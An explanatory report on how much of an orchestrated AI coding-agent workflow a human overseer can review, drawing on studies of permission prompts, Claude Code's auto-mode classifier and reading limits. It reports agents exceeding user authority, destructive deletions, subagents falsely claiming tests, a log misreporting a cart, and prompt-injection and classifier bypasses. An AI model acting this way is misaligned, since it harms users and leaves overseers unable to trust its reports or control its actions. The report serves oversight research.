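# How Much of an Orchestrated AI Workflow a Human Overseer Can Meaningfully Review

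## What is an orchestrated AI workflow, and what would count as reviewing it?

An orchestrated AI workflow is a task that one AI agent splits into steps and assigns to tools or other agents. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for instance by editing files, running commands or using a web browser. The orchestrator is the agent that plans and delegates the work, and subagents are the agents that carry out delegated parts and report back. The overseer is the person who is responsible for checking the workflow and can stop or change it.

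Usually the overseer is the same person who asked for the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that users of agents pursue their own goal while also approving actions, judging their safety and trying to foresee their consequences. They do this for work whose method they did not choose. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe delegation to an agent as a transfer of discretion, in which the user hands over both the task and the judgment about how to do it. A review of such work therefore has to cover the agent's choices as well as its answer.

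### One workflow from request to result

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a feature that closely fits the definition. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* includes a sample request to audit every route handler in a web application for missing authentication checks. A route handler is the code that answers requests to one address, and an authentication check is the code that establishes who is making the request. Suppose a developer asks for this audit and also wants Claude, the underlying model, to add the missing checks.

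Claude begins by writing the plan as a short program. In Anthropic's sample, one subagent lists the files, and the program then starts another subagent for each file. The developer's version also needs a stage in which subagents edit the files. Each subagent reads code and runs commands in its own conversation, and according to Anthropic, only its final message goes back to the parent. The program collects these messages, Claude receives what the program returns, and the developer gets a final report. By default, up to 16 subagents work at once, and a single run can use up to 1,000. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes a developer who used hundreds of agents in parallel to translate the programming tool Bun from one language to another.

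The developer can look at this work in several places, and each gives a different part of it.

Before the run, Claude Code can display the planned phases, with an option to read the whole program. The phase names don't show how a subagent will recognise a missing check or repair one. Passi and Singh call the distance between what the user asked for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". Someone who reads JavaScript can learn more from the program. Anthropic's sample ends with a line that discards empty results, including those left by subagents that stall on every attempt. A file whose auditor never finished would be missing from the returned findings, and its absence would look the same as a result with no problems. A developer who spotted that line could ask for a count of failures. However, the plan does not always appear. In auto mode, which Anthropic's *permission modes*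 lists as the starting mode for terminal sessions in current versions, the developer approves the first workflow launch and later ones start without a prompt.

A permission prompt is a request to approve one action before the agent takes it. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve most file edits, shell commands and network requests; in auto mode, another model reviews them instead. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a prompt from a background subagent appears in the main session with the subagent's name. The user then judges a single action, but the files the subagent read beforehand and its reasons for the action are in a separate conversation that the user may never have opened.

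While the subagents work, a progress view lists the phases and the number of agents in each. An overseer can open an agent to see its instructions, recent tool calls and result, then expand the entry to see each listed call's input and the start of its output. The view omits earlier calls and the rest of a long output. The fuller record is the trace, the sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. Claude Code stores subagent transcripts in separate files, which it deletes after 30 days by default.

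Even a complete log can be inaccurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use Magentic-UI, a research interface for an agent that operates a web browser. One participant asked the agent to order a pizza, then to add garlic puffs and fries. The log listed all three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

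The changed files are better evidence, because they are the product itself. Programmers usually read them as a diff, which compares the old and new text. A diff doesn't show files that the workflow should have changed but didn't, or actions outside the files, such as a command sent to a server. It also shows little about the method. In a computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, researchers asked an agent to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged the values for each fly and then across flies, but it used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the true mean, so the output passed the laboratory's tolerance test, and the team found the error only when they went back over the steps.

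The final report comes last. In a dynamic workflow, the intermediate results stay in the program's variables, so Claude writes the report without seeing the subagents' tool calls. If a subagent falsely claims to have tested an edit, the claim can reach the developer without anyone checking it against the trace. Anthropic has other subagents try to refute findings before they reach the report, which removes some errors but adds more work that the developer has not seen.

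### Before, during and after

A person can review an action before it happens, watch a run in progress, or audit the work afterwards. The category depends on when the review occurs relative to the action. A permission prompt to edit a file may appear in the middle of a run, but it is still approval in advance because the file has not changed yet.

Approval in advance is the only one of these that can prevent a harmful action altogether, but the overseer has to decide from a description and cannot inspect the action's effects. Monitoring shows some effects while there is still time to limit them, but the overseer has to interpret partial, changing evidence as fast as the agents work. In a dynamic workflow, the developer can pause the run, stop it, or stop and restart a single agent, but cannot sign off on the work partway through. Anthropic advises anyone who wants that to run each stage as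 a separate workflow. An audit offers the most evidence and the most time to examine it, but it may come too late. The developer can restore an edited file from an earlier version but cannot undo the leak of a password.

Most of what is known about how people divide their effort among these comes from small studies. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers talked most about reviewing finished work and rarely monitored agents in real time. One who tried to redirect a running agent found that it did not get back on track, and that the only remedy was to stop, rewrite the request and start again. The researchers suspect that monitoring was rare because these developers handed over small tasks that finished quickly,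 which limits how far the findings apply to a run with hundreds of subagents.

Their other finding applies more easily to orchestrated workflows. Several developers judged finished work by the quality of its plan, assuming the agent had followed it. But a plan is written before the run, so it can't show what the agent did. An agent could have a sound plan for auditing every route handler and still skip six of them.

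### What makes a review meaningful

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give the most explicit account of what an overseer needs. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and from this they derive that oversight is effective if and only if the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" as interchangeable.

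Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone who can only observe lacks it, and so does someone with only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. A developer who can refuse an edit has causal power over it, but one who learns of the edit after release has that power only to the extent that reversing the edit still prevents the harm.

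Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including which risk is present and which action would reduce it. It doesn't require perfect knowledge. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the monitoring part into steps that can fail separately. The information has to be available, and the overseer has to detect the relevant cue in it and then interpret that cue correctly. Suppose the thirtieth file in the developer's diff still lacks an authentication check. The information is available, but the developer may scroll past the missing check, or notice it and wrongly conclude that this route is meant to be public.

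Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through, which includes staying focused on the task. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles when the job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. The oversight then fails even if the person is conscientious and well informed. Exhaustion weakens self-control, and so does automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself.

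An overseer has fitting intentions when they want to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due. Being both user and overseer makes this harder, because the developer who must scrutinise the repairs may also have promised them by Friday. Procedures can add to the problem. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may leave an output alone if they doubt they could justify the override.

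Putting a person in the loop does not guarantee any of these conditions. Someone can watch the progress view without a working stop control, without understanding the code, while half asleep and mainly wanting to finish. A recorded approval doesn't prove that the conditions were met either, because the log entry is the same whether the person read carefully for ten minutes or approved by reflex. A working permission prompt is useful because it gives the overseer causal power over one action, but whether the overseer can use that power well depends on the other three conditions, which the prompt does not ensure. Passi and Singh call oversight nominal when it consists of a pause button or an approval prompt without the visibility and control needed to act on it. The distinction between nominal and effective oversight also matters legally, because the European Union's AI Act requires effective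 oversight of high-risk systems.

Effectiveness comes in degrees, and the paper acknowledges that its four conditions do not settle how much is enough for a given setting. Gaube and colleagues assess oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The two approaches are compatible, and this report uses both. Meaningful review here means review with the evidence, time, skill and authority to catch and correct a consequential error, judged by how often it does so. Measuring that frequency is necessary because the conditions help explain why a review fails but cannot show whether it does.

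### Catch rate, false rejection and base rate

The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful or wrong. The catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong items that the reviewer stops. The false rejection rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer stops. The last two are the hit rate and false-alarm rate of signal detection theory, which *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) defines in the same way.

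Take an invented workflow with 1,000 actions, of which 5 are harmful. The base rate is 0.5%.

| Reviewer | Harmful actions stopped, of 5 | Sound actions rejected, of 995 | Decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 99.5% |
| Reads and judges | 4 (80%) | 50 (5%) | 94.9% |
| Rejects everything | 5 (100%) | 995 (100%) | 0.5% |

When errors are rare, overall accuracy, the share of decisions that are right, is close to useless as a measure of oversight. The reviewer who approves everything scores highest, despite missing all five harmful actions. The reviewer who stops four of them scores almost five points lower, because there are so many sound actions that mistakenly refusing even a small share of them outweighs the harmful ones stopped.

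The low base rate also shapes how the work looks to the person doing it. Write *b* for the base rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false rejection rate. The share of rejections that are justified is then

*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

For the reviewer in the middle row, only 4 out of 54 rejections are justified, or about 7%, even though the reviewer is quite good at the job. If 50 of the 1,000 actions were harmful and the reviewer's two rates stayed the same, about 40 out of 88 rejections would be justified, or a little under half.

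A catch rate means little without the false rejection rate, because an overseer who rejects every second action unread will still catch half the harmful ones on average. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, uses signal detection theory to separate sensitivity from the criterion. Sensitivity is how well the overseer tells flawed work from sound work, and the criterion is how much evidence of a problem the overseer requires before rejecting. The standard measure of sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*), where *c* is the catch rate, *f* is the false rejection rate, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. It is zero for the overseer who rejects every second action unread and about 2.5 for the reviewer in the middle row. Telling an overseer to be stricter can raise the catch rate only by lowering the amount of evidence required, in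 which case the overseer also rejects more sound work.

For the same reason, raw approval rates are weak evidence of how well people review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject only 3% of individual permission requests. Those users might be reviewing mostly harmless requests very well, or hardly reviewing at all. Catch rates also don't account for severity. A reviewer who stops four out of five harmful actions has a catch rate of 80% whether the fifth misspells a log message or deletes the customer database.

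## How much does a workflow produce, and how much can one person read?

A reviewer can catch errors only in what they look at, so their available time limits the share of errors they can catch, however skilled or attentive they are. That limit can be very low for agent work, because agents write much faster than people read.

### How much agents write

SWE-chat is a public collection of coding sessions that developers recorded while using agents on their own projects. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed a release with 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls, which are single actions such as opening a file or running a command. The 5,475 sessions with any tool calls averaged 65 each. The transcripts contain about 2.7 million entries, or 460 per session. Only 1,148 of the calls, about one in 310, matched a pattern for commands that are hard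 to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports how much text a workflow produces as well as how many actions it takes. Across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, each user prompt led on average to about 10 actions and 2,400 words of output. A typical session had about four turns, so roughly 40 actions and 9,600 words. These word counts include only what Claude wrote. To tell whether an action made sense, a reviewer often also needs to read the files Claude opened and the results of its commands.

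The people who know most about a task are best placed to judge the work, but they also have the most to read. In sessions where Anthropic's classifier rated the user a novice, a prompt typically produced about 600 words, compared with 3,200 in expert sessions. Agents also now do more between human messages. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* reports that among Anthropic staff, the longest run of uninterrupted actions rose from 9.8 to 21.2 between February and August 2025, while human turns per task fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

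Projects with many agents produce far more. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents took in 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote 140 million. The finished compiler had about 100,000 lines. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the working environment, and left the agents to work on their own.

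The best figures for a whole organisation come from Anthropic, which is probably an extreme case. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 the company's agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. According to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), the researchers added up the running time of sessions that employees directed themselves, left out any wait longer than 30 minutes, and compared the total with a 40-hour week for each employee. Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study, adds that subagents count separately, so ten working side by side for an hour add ten hours. In the research organisation, the ratio of agent hours to employee hours was 19 to 1. These figures exclude agents that run without an employee directing them.

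### How long it takes to read

Marc Brysbaert combined 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019) and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most people fall between 175 and 300.

A session of 59 tool calls, a little below the SWE-chat average, would produce a trace of 59,000 words if each call came with 1,000 words of text. Reading it straight through would take a little over four hours. The 1,000 is an assumption, and Anthropic's averages work out to 240 words per action, which would cut the same session to about 14,000 words and one hour. The actual reading time would be longer than an hour, depending on how many tool results the reviewer opens, because the 240 words don't include those results and a single test log can have thousands of words.

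The same reading speed gives these times for larger amounts of work:

| Work | Words the agents wrote | Time to read them once |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt in Claude Code, on average | 2,400 | 10 minutes |
| One session of four prompts | 9,600 | 40 minutes |
| One week of an Anthropic engineer's or researcher's agents | about 6.4 million | 445 hours |
| The C compiler | about 105 million | 7,350 hours |

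The weekly figure comes from Wilmers and colleagues, who converted tokens at 0.75 words each and assumed a slightly faster reader, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists the hours needed to read a week of agent output by department: 12 in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. Hochstein points out that a week has only 168 hours. The engineering figure is an average, so a few people who run very many agents may account for much of it, and the typical engineer may be less far behind. The table converts the compiler's output in the same way, and reading it would take one person more than three and a half years of full-time work.

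An engineer who read for ten hours a week would get through about 2% of the average engineering output. If they chose passages at random and missed nothing in them, they would catch only about 2% of the errors. To catch more, they would need some way to tell which passages are more likely to contain errors.

A reviewer doesn't have to read the whole trace. Much of it is an agent opening files and repeating commands, and a developer worried about deletions can search for the one call in 310 that might be hard to undo. The finished product is usually shorter than the trace, but checking code is much slower than reading prose.

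Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk examined review speed in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009), using programs from a training method in which developers review their own work before testing it. At 200 lines an hour or slower, code reviews found more than half of the defects. The reviewers had just written the code themselves, an advantage that the overseer of an agent doesn't have. SmartBear, a company that sells code review software, recommends a higher limit of 500 lines an hour, based on about 2,500 reviews at the technology company Cisco. That number deserves less weight because SmartBear has a commercial interest and because the Cisco study counted the defects that reviewers reported per line of code, without knowing how many they had missed.

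At 200 lines an hour, inspecting the 100,000-line compiler would take 500 hours, or twelve and a half working weeks. At SmartBear's limit, it would take five weeks. Both are a small fraction of the time needed to read the trace, but longer than the two weeks the agents took to write the program. Based on Kemerer and Paulk's result, even the slower inspection could miss nearly half of the defects. A silent defect, one that passes the visible checks, may take far longer to find than an average one.

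### How many agents one person can supervise

Overseers who can't read everything may still be able to visit each agent in turn. The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich studied this problem for robots in the early 2000s, and called the number of robots that one person can operate at once the fan-out. In its usual form, the formula is

fan-out = *N* / *I* + 1,

where *N* is the time an agent can run unattended before its work suffers, and *I* is the time each check takes. With 30 minutes unattended and 10 minutes per check, the answer is 4. The overseer spends ten minutes on one agent and sets it going again, which leaves 30 minutes to check three others before the first needs attention.

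This upper limit assumes the overseer loses no time between checks. But someone who returns to an agent after half an hour has to recall what it was doing and why. If that takes three minutes, each check takes 13 minutes instead of 10, and the fan-out drops to 3.3, so the overseer can handle only three agents.

Queues lower this capacity further. The formula works when agents need attention in rotation, but if two finish together, one has to wait, and a check that overruns delays every agent behind it. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (2008), Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added such waiting times to a model of one operator controlling several drones, and the number of drones the operator could handle fell by up to 67%. The largest part of the delay came from operators not realising that a drone needed them. Even in a highly automated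 system, where the operator stepped in only for exceptions, this kind of delay lowered capacity by 36%.

Some errors also do harm before the overseer can get to them. In the example with four agents, an agent that goes wrong just after a check runs for half an hour before anyone looks at it again, and it can delete a database in a second. An overseer could go to the urgent cases first if the agents marked them reliably, but according to an engineer whom Hochstein quotes from the study, agents at Anthropic don't. The engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as if they had cut a finger. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, includes oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures to expect when many agents interact.

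There is a further difficulty with applying the formula to language models. Telling a robot where to go next takes about as long whether it has been driving for five minutes or for fifty. An agent that has worked for longer has produced more to check. Suppose it writes *w* words a minute and the overseer reads all of them at *r* words a minute. After *t* minutes of work, the check takes *tw*/*r* minutes, so

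fan-out = *t* / (*tw*/*r*) + 1 = *r*/*w* + 1.

Letting agents run for longer doesn't help an overseer who means to read everything, because the reading time grows in proportion and the fan-out stays the same. At a reading speed of 238 words a minute, the example with 30 and 10 minutes holds only if the agent writes no more than about 80 words a minute. If the agent writes as fast as the person reads, the fan-out is 2, and if it writes faster, the fan-out is lower.

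Most stretches of unattended work are short. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a median of about 45 seconds for Claude Code. The longest one in a thousand lasted under 25 minutes in October 2025 and over 45 minutes by January 2026. If a prompt leads to 45 seconds of work and ten minutes of reading, the fan-out is about 1.1, which means one person can keep up with about one agent. This estimate is rough because it combines a median running time with an average amount of output from a different dataset, but it is far below the 16 subagents that a Claude Code workflow runs at once by default. Someone who supervises 16 subagents has to rely on samples, tests, summaries or other agents for most of what they know about the work.

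The fan-out also measures only how many agents a person can keep busy. Hastier checks raise it, however many errors they miss.

### Where the time goes at Anthropic

Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck for agents' output at Anthropic. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in employees' Claude sessions waiting for a person. This is weaker evidence of overload than it may seem, because an agent also waits when its user is at lunch or has moved on to something else. Hochstein also notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

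Employees have responded with what the study calls meta-work, building and running systems for managing agents instead of doing the task itself. Its share of their interactive Claude sessions rose from 10% to 22%. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study, dates the lower figure to autumn 2025 and the higher one to spring 2026. Infrastructure teams had the highest share, at 29%.

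The 22% figure is a share of sessions, so it reflects what employees ask Claude to do, not how they divide their working time. An hour spent reading a diff without opening Claude, for example, isn't counted. The category also includes more than checking agents. Park explains that an automatic classifier sorted a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries, and counted a session as meta-work if it involved writing reusable instructions for Claude, planning or reviewing for other agents, building dashboards and monitoring, or documenting how to work. One-line summaries contain little detail, and Anthropic did not publish the underlying data. The direction of the change is more credible than its exact size, partly because a staff survey from April 2026 points the same way. Token Runner reports that 20% of answers to a question about how AI had changed employees' daily work described a shift from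 doing the work to managing Claudes.

People do much of this meta-work so that they have less to read. Hochstein's examples from the study include an agent that sorts other agents' requests and one that reviews another agent's output.

Outside Anthropic, the evidence on code review as a bottleneck is thinner. Faros AI, which sells analytics to engineering departments, compared teams using data on more than 10,000 developers in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes), and their review times were 91% longer. That fits the idea that writing code has outpaced reviewing it. But the teams chose how much AI to use, so they may have differed in other ways, and a longer review time can mean more careful reading or just a longer wait for a reviewer.

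Anthropic's engineers were making about five times as many code commits, or saved sets of changes, as in December 2025, and nobody can have read all of that as closely as before. Wilmers and colleagues therefore compared code that agents wrote with code that the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. They found no difference in how much of it the company deleted or reversed within 90 days. This is good evidence that the agents' code did not cause noticeably more trouble, and a reason not to be too alarmed. It is weaker evidence about errors that review missed, because people reverse a change only after finding something wrong with it, and they may find less when they read less.

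## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve each one?

To answer a permission prompt, a developer reads one command, often a single line, and decides whether the agent may run it. Someone who could never read a whole trace might still judge each command as it comes up, and refusing a dangerous one prevents the harm altogether. The largest test of whether people refuse the right commands is an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code on most subscription plans.

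### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study was about. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

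The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, the model that decides whether to allow or block an action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
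|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

There is little sign here that people can back up a model by catching what it misses. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Requiring approval from both for every command would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier stopped alone.

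The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Fatigue or habit could explain the difference, but people who click through prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach the fiftieth. Eric Brandwine of Amazon Security, whose company sells agents, describes a similar decline in review quality in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* (2026), but he offers no data.

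Anthropic was justifying a change to its product, so the experiment's design deserves scrutiny. With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. A bigger problem than chance is that the testers had nothing of their own to lose. A tester who approved deleting a folder may have seen the danger and reasoned, correctly, that nothing in a test environment mattered. Developers protecting their own customer database would probably look harder. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made them more likely to refuse. The experiment shows that people can approve obvious dangers most of the time, but the catch rate for developers doing their own work may be well above or below 13.6%.

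Anthropic's article also gives no false rejection rate for the testers. If they rejected 3% of ordinary prompts, the rate at which Claude Code's users reject prompts in general, their sensitivity, *d′*, would be about 0.8. After 50 prompts it would be about 0.2, and they would barely be able to tell a dangerous command from a routine one. By comparison, the hypothetical reviewer who stopped four out of five harmful actions had a *d′* of about 2.5.

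A smaller experiment had a very different result. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of tasks such as email, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants asked to approve each action separately stopped about 60% of those 7. In another group, an automatic reviewer stopped about 54%, a difference that could easily be chance in a study this small.

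Several features of Yan's study probably made the task easier. The prompts described actions in plain language, and participants had just practised on examples of each kind of consequence. They had only 18 decisions to make, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so they met problems often. An overseer of a real workflow may see hundreds of harmless commands before a harmful one. Still, the result is good evidence that people using approval prompts can do better than a catch rate near 14%.

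Reducing the number of prompts did not by itself raise the catch rate. A third group in Yan's experiment set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of consequence beforehand. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group stopped only about 40% of the overreaching actions. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they approved more than half of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

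### Approval rates and standing permissions

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, put the figure at 93%. The company thinks many users approve prompts by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

A high approval rate doesn't show whether people are reviewing carefully, because even an excellent reviewer approves nearly everything when almost all the prompts are harmless. In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier approved 99.6% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions, which is higher than human users' rate, and still caught 83% of a separate set of actions that had gone too far. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, but a plan gives them more to disagree with than a routine command does.

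Standing permissions are better evidence that people are avoiding the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

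Some of these choices may be sensible, since a developer who runs the agent in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from anything valuable, risks little by letting it act without approval. Anthropic's figures don't separate these users from the rest. But users can't refuse a command they are never asked to approve. If standing permissions covered half of all dangerous commands, a reviewer who refused 13.6% of the other half would stop only 6.8% of the total.

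Approval can also fail for reasons other than inattention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had been too uninformative to judge, with some reports counted under both. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. These cases show that even an alert overseer may lack the epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues require, because a prompt typically displays the command and not its effects. The reports only cover cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often prompts work.

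### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's other comparison uses real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 means damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, the live data a business depends on. At that level or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The manually approved sessions had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

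The main objection to the experiment doesn't apply to these sessions, since the users had real projects at stake. But the users chose their own mode. In March, Anthropic had advised against replacing careful review with auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure. Anyone who followed that advice would use manual approval where errors do the most damage, so manual sessions could contain more severe harm even if the human reviewers were better than the classifier.

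The gap could also come from how the safety systems flag sessions. Suppose there are 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 auto mode sessions, and the two modes are equally safe, with serious harm in 10 sessions of each. If the systems flag all the harmful sessions, but flag 160 manual sessions and 400 auto mode sessions in total, then serious harm appears in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.5% of the flagged auto mode sessions. The comparison agrees with the experiment, but it is hard to give it much weight without knowing how many sessions of each kind the systems flagged, and why.

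### How good is the classifier?

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive justification can't influence the decision, and removes the results of tool calls because they may contain hostile text. The classifier doesn't check file reads, or edits to files inside the project. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

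In an orchestrated workflow, a subagent receives its instructions from the orchestrator, and a classifier that saw only the subagent's conversation would treat them as the user's own request. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task when the orchestrator delegates it and check the subagent's full history of actions when the work comes back. The first check can stop the delegation, but the second only adds a warning to the results.

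In March, Anthropic tested the classifier, then running on its Sonnet 4.6 model, on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, asking Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request) does not give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

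Anthropic also wrote in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who approve every action carefully. In August it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice would make little sense if careful reviewers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The company's claim is about typical users who click through prompts, and the experiment supports that claim much better than it supports abandoning human review.

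The day after the August announcement, the software developer Simon Willison agreed that auto mode is a better solution than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He worried more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads, such as a web page, and he wanted more independent confirmation on that subject.

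Anthropic's evidence on prompt injection came from Trajectory Labs, which it commissioned to test Claude Code version 2.1.205. None of 720 attempted attacks succeeded in auto mode. However, the average success rate was just 0.09% when Anthropic's latest models ran without auto mode or any other added safeguard. Because the models resisted almost every attack on their own, the test provides little evidence about the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier more directly by inserting artificial attacks into recorded coding sessions. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, although Anthropic had seen some of those attacks while making the changes.

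Tests from outside the company have been less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested an early version of auto mode soon after its release. The test used 128 requests for infrastructure work that made the user's aim clear but not the exact target, the acceptable extent of the changes or the level of risk. Auto mode let through 81% of the resulting actions that exceeded the user's authority. One reason was that the classifier doesn't see edits to project files, which made up more than a third of all the actions that changed something.

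The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it judged. It blocked 29.7% of those that went too far and 31.9% of those that were acceptable, so it could not tell them apart on these requests. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to their deliberately ambiguous tasks and do not regard the two results as contradictory. Ambiguity matters a lot in a long workflow, though, because the user usually can't specify every target in advance.

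*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test, which used Claude Code version 2.1.288. Harm occurred in 14.8% of 682 tasks in one benchmark and in 62.7% of 102 tasks in another, where a harmless-looking command set off destructive code hidden inside a tool. These figures differ from miss rates because they count all tasks, including any in which the agent never attempted the harmful action. The researchers replaced the classifier's model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and used a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent, so the results are better evidence about the design of auto mode than about the product Anthropic's customers use. A person reading the same prompts in the second benchmark would have seen the same harmless-looking commands.

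Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports that since the August announcement the security researcher Johann Rehberger has also got harmful code past the classifier with Anthropic's Opus 5 model. Willison concludes that agents exposed to attackers are safe only in a sandbox.

The 89% catch rate applies to clearly dangerous commands, and the classifier can do far worse when the danger depends on what the user meant or on code that the command runs. No human reviewers judged the ambiguous or disguised actions in these tests. A developer who knows which servers matter and what they meant by a request might do better than the classifier on the ambiguous actions, but that is a guess.

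### Approving less and interrupting more

People can also oversee an agent by interrupting it as it works, rather than approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions auto-approved every action in about 20% of their sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (the stretches of work between human messages) among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

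Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. New users check actions before they happen, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If experienced users had stopped caring, they would probably interrupt less. On this interpretation, the tester experiment measured only the method that experienced users tend to abandon, and a low catch rate at the approval prompt need not mean poor oversight overall.

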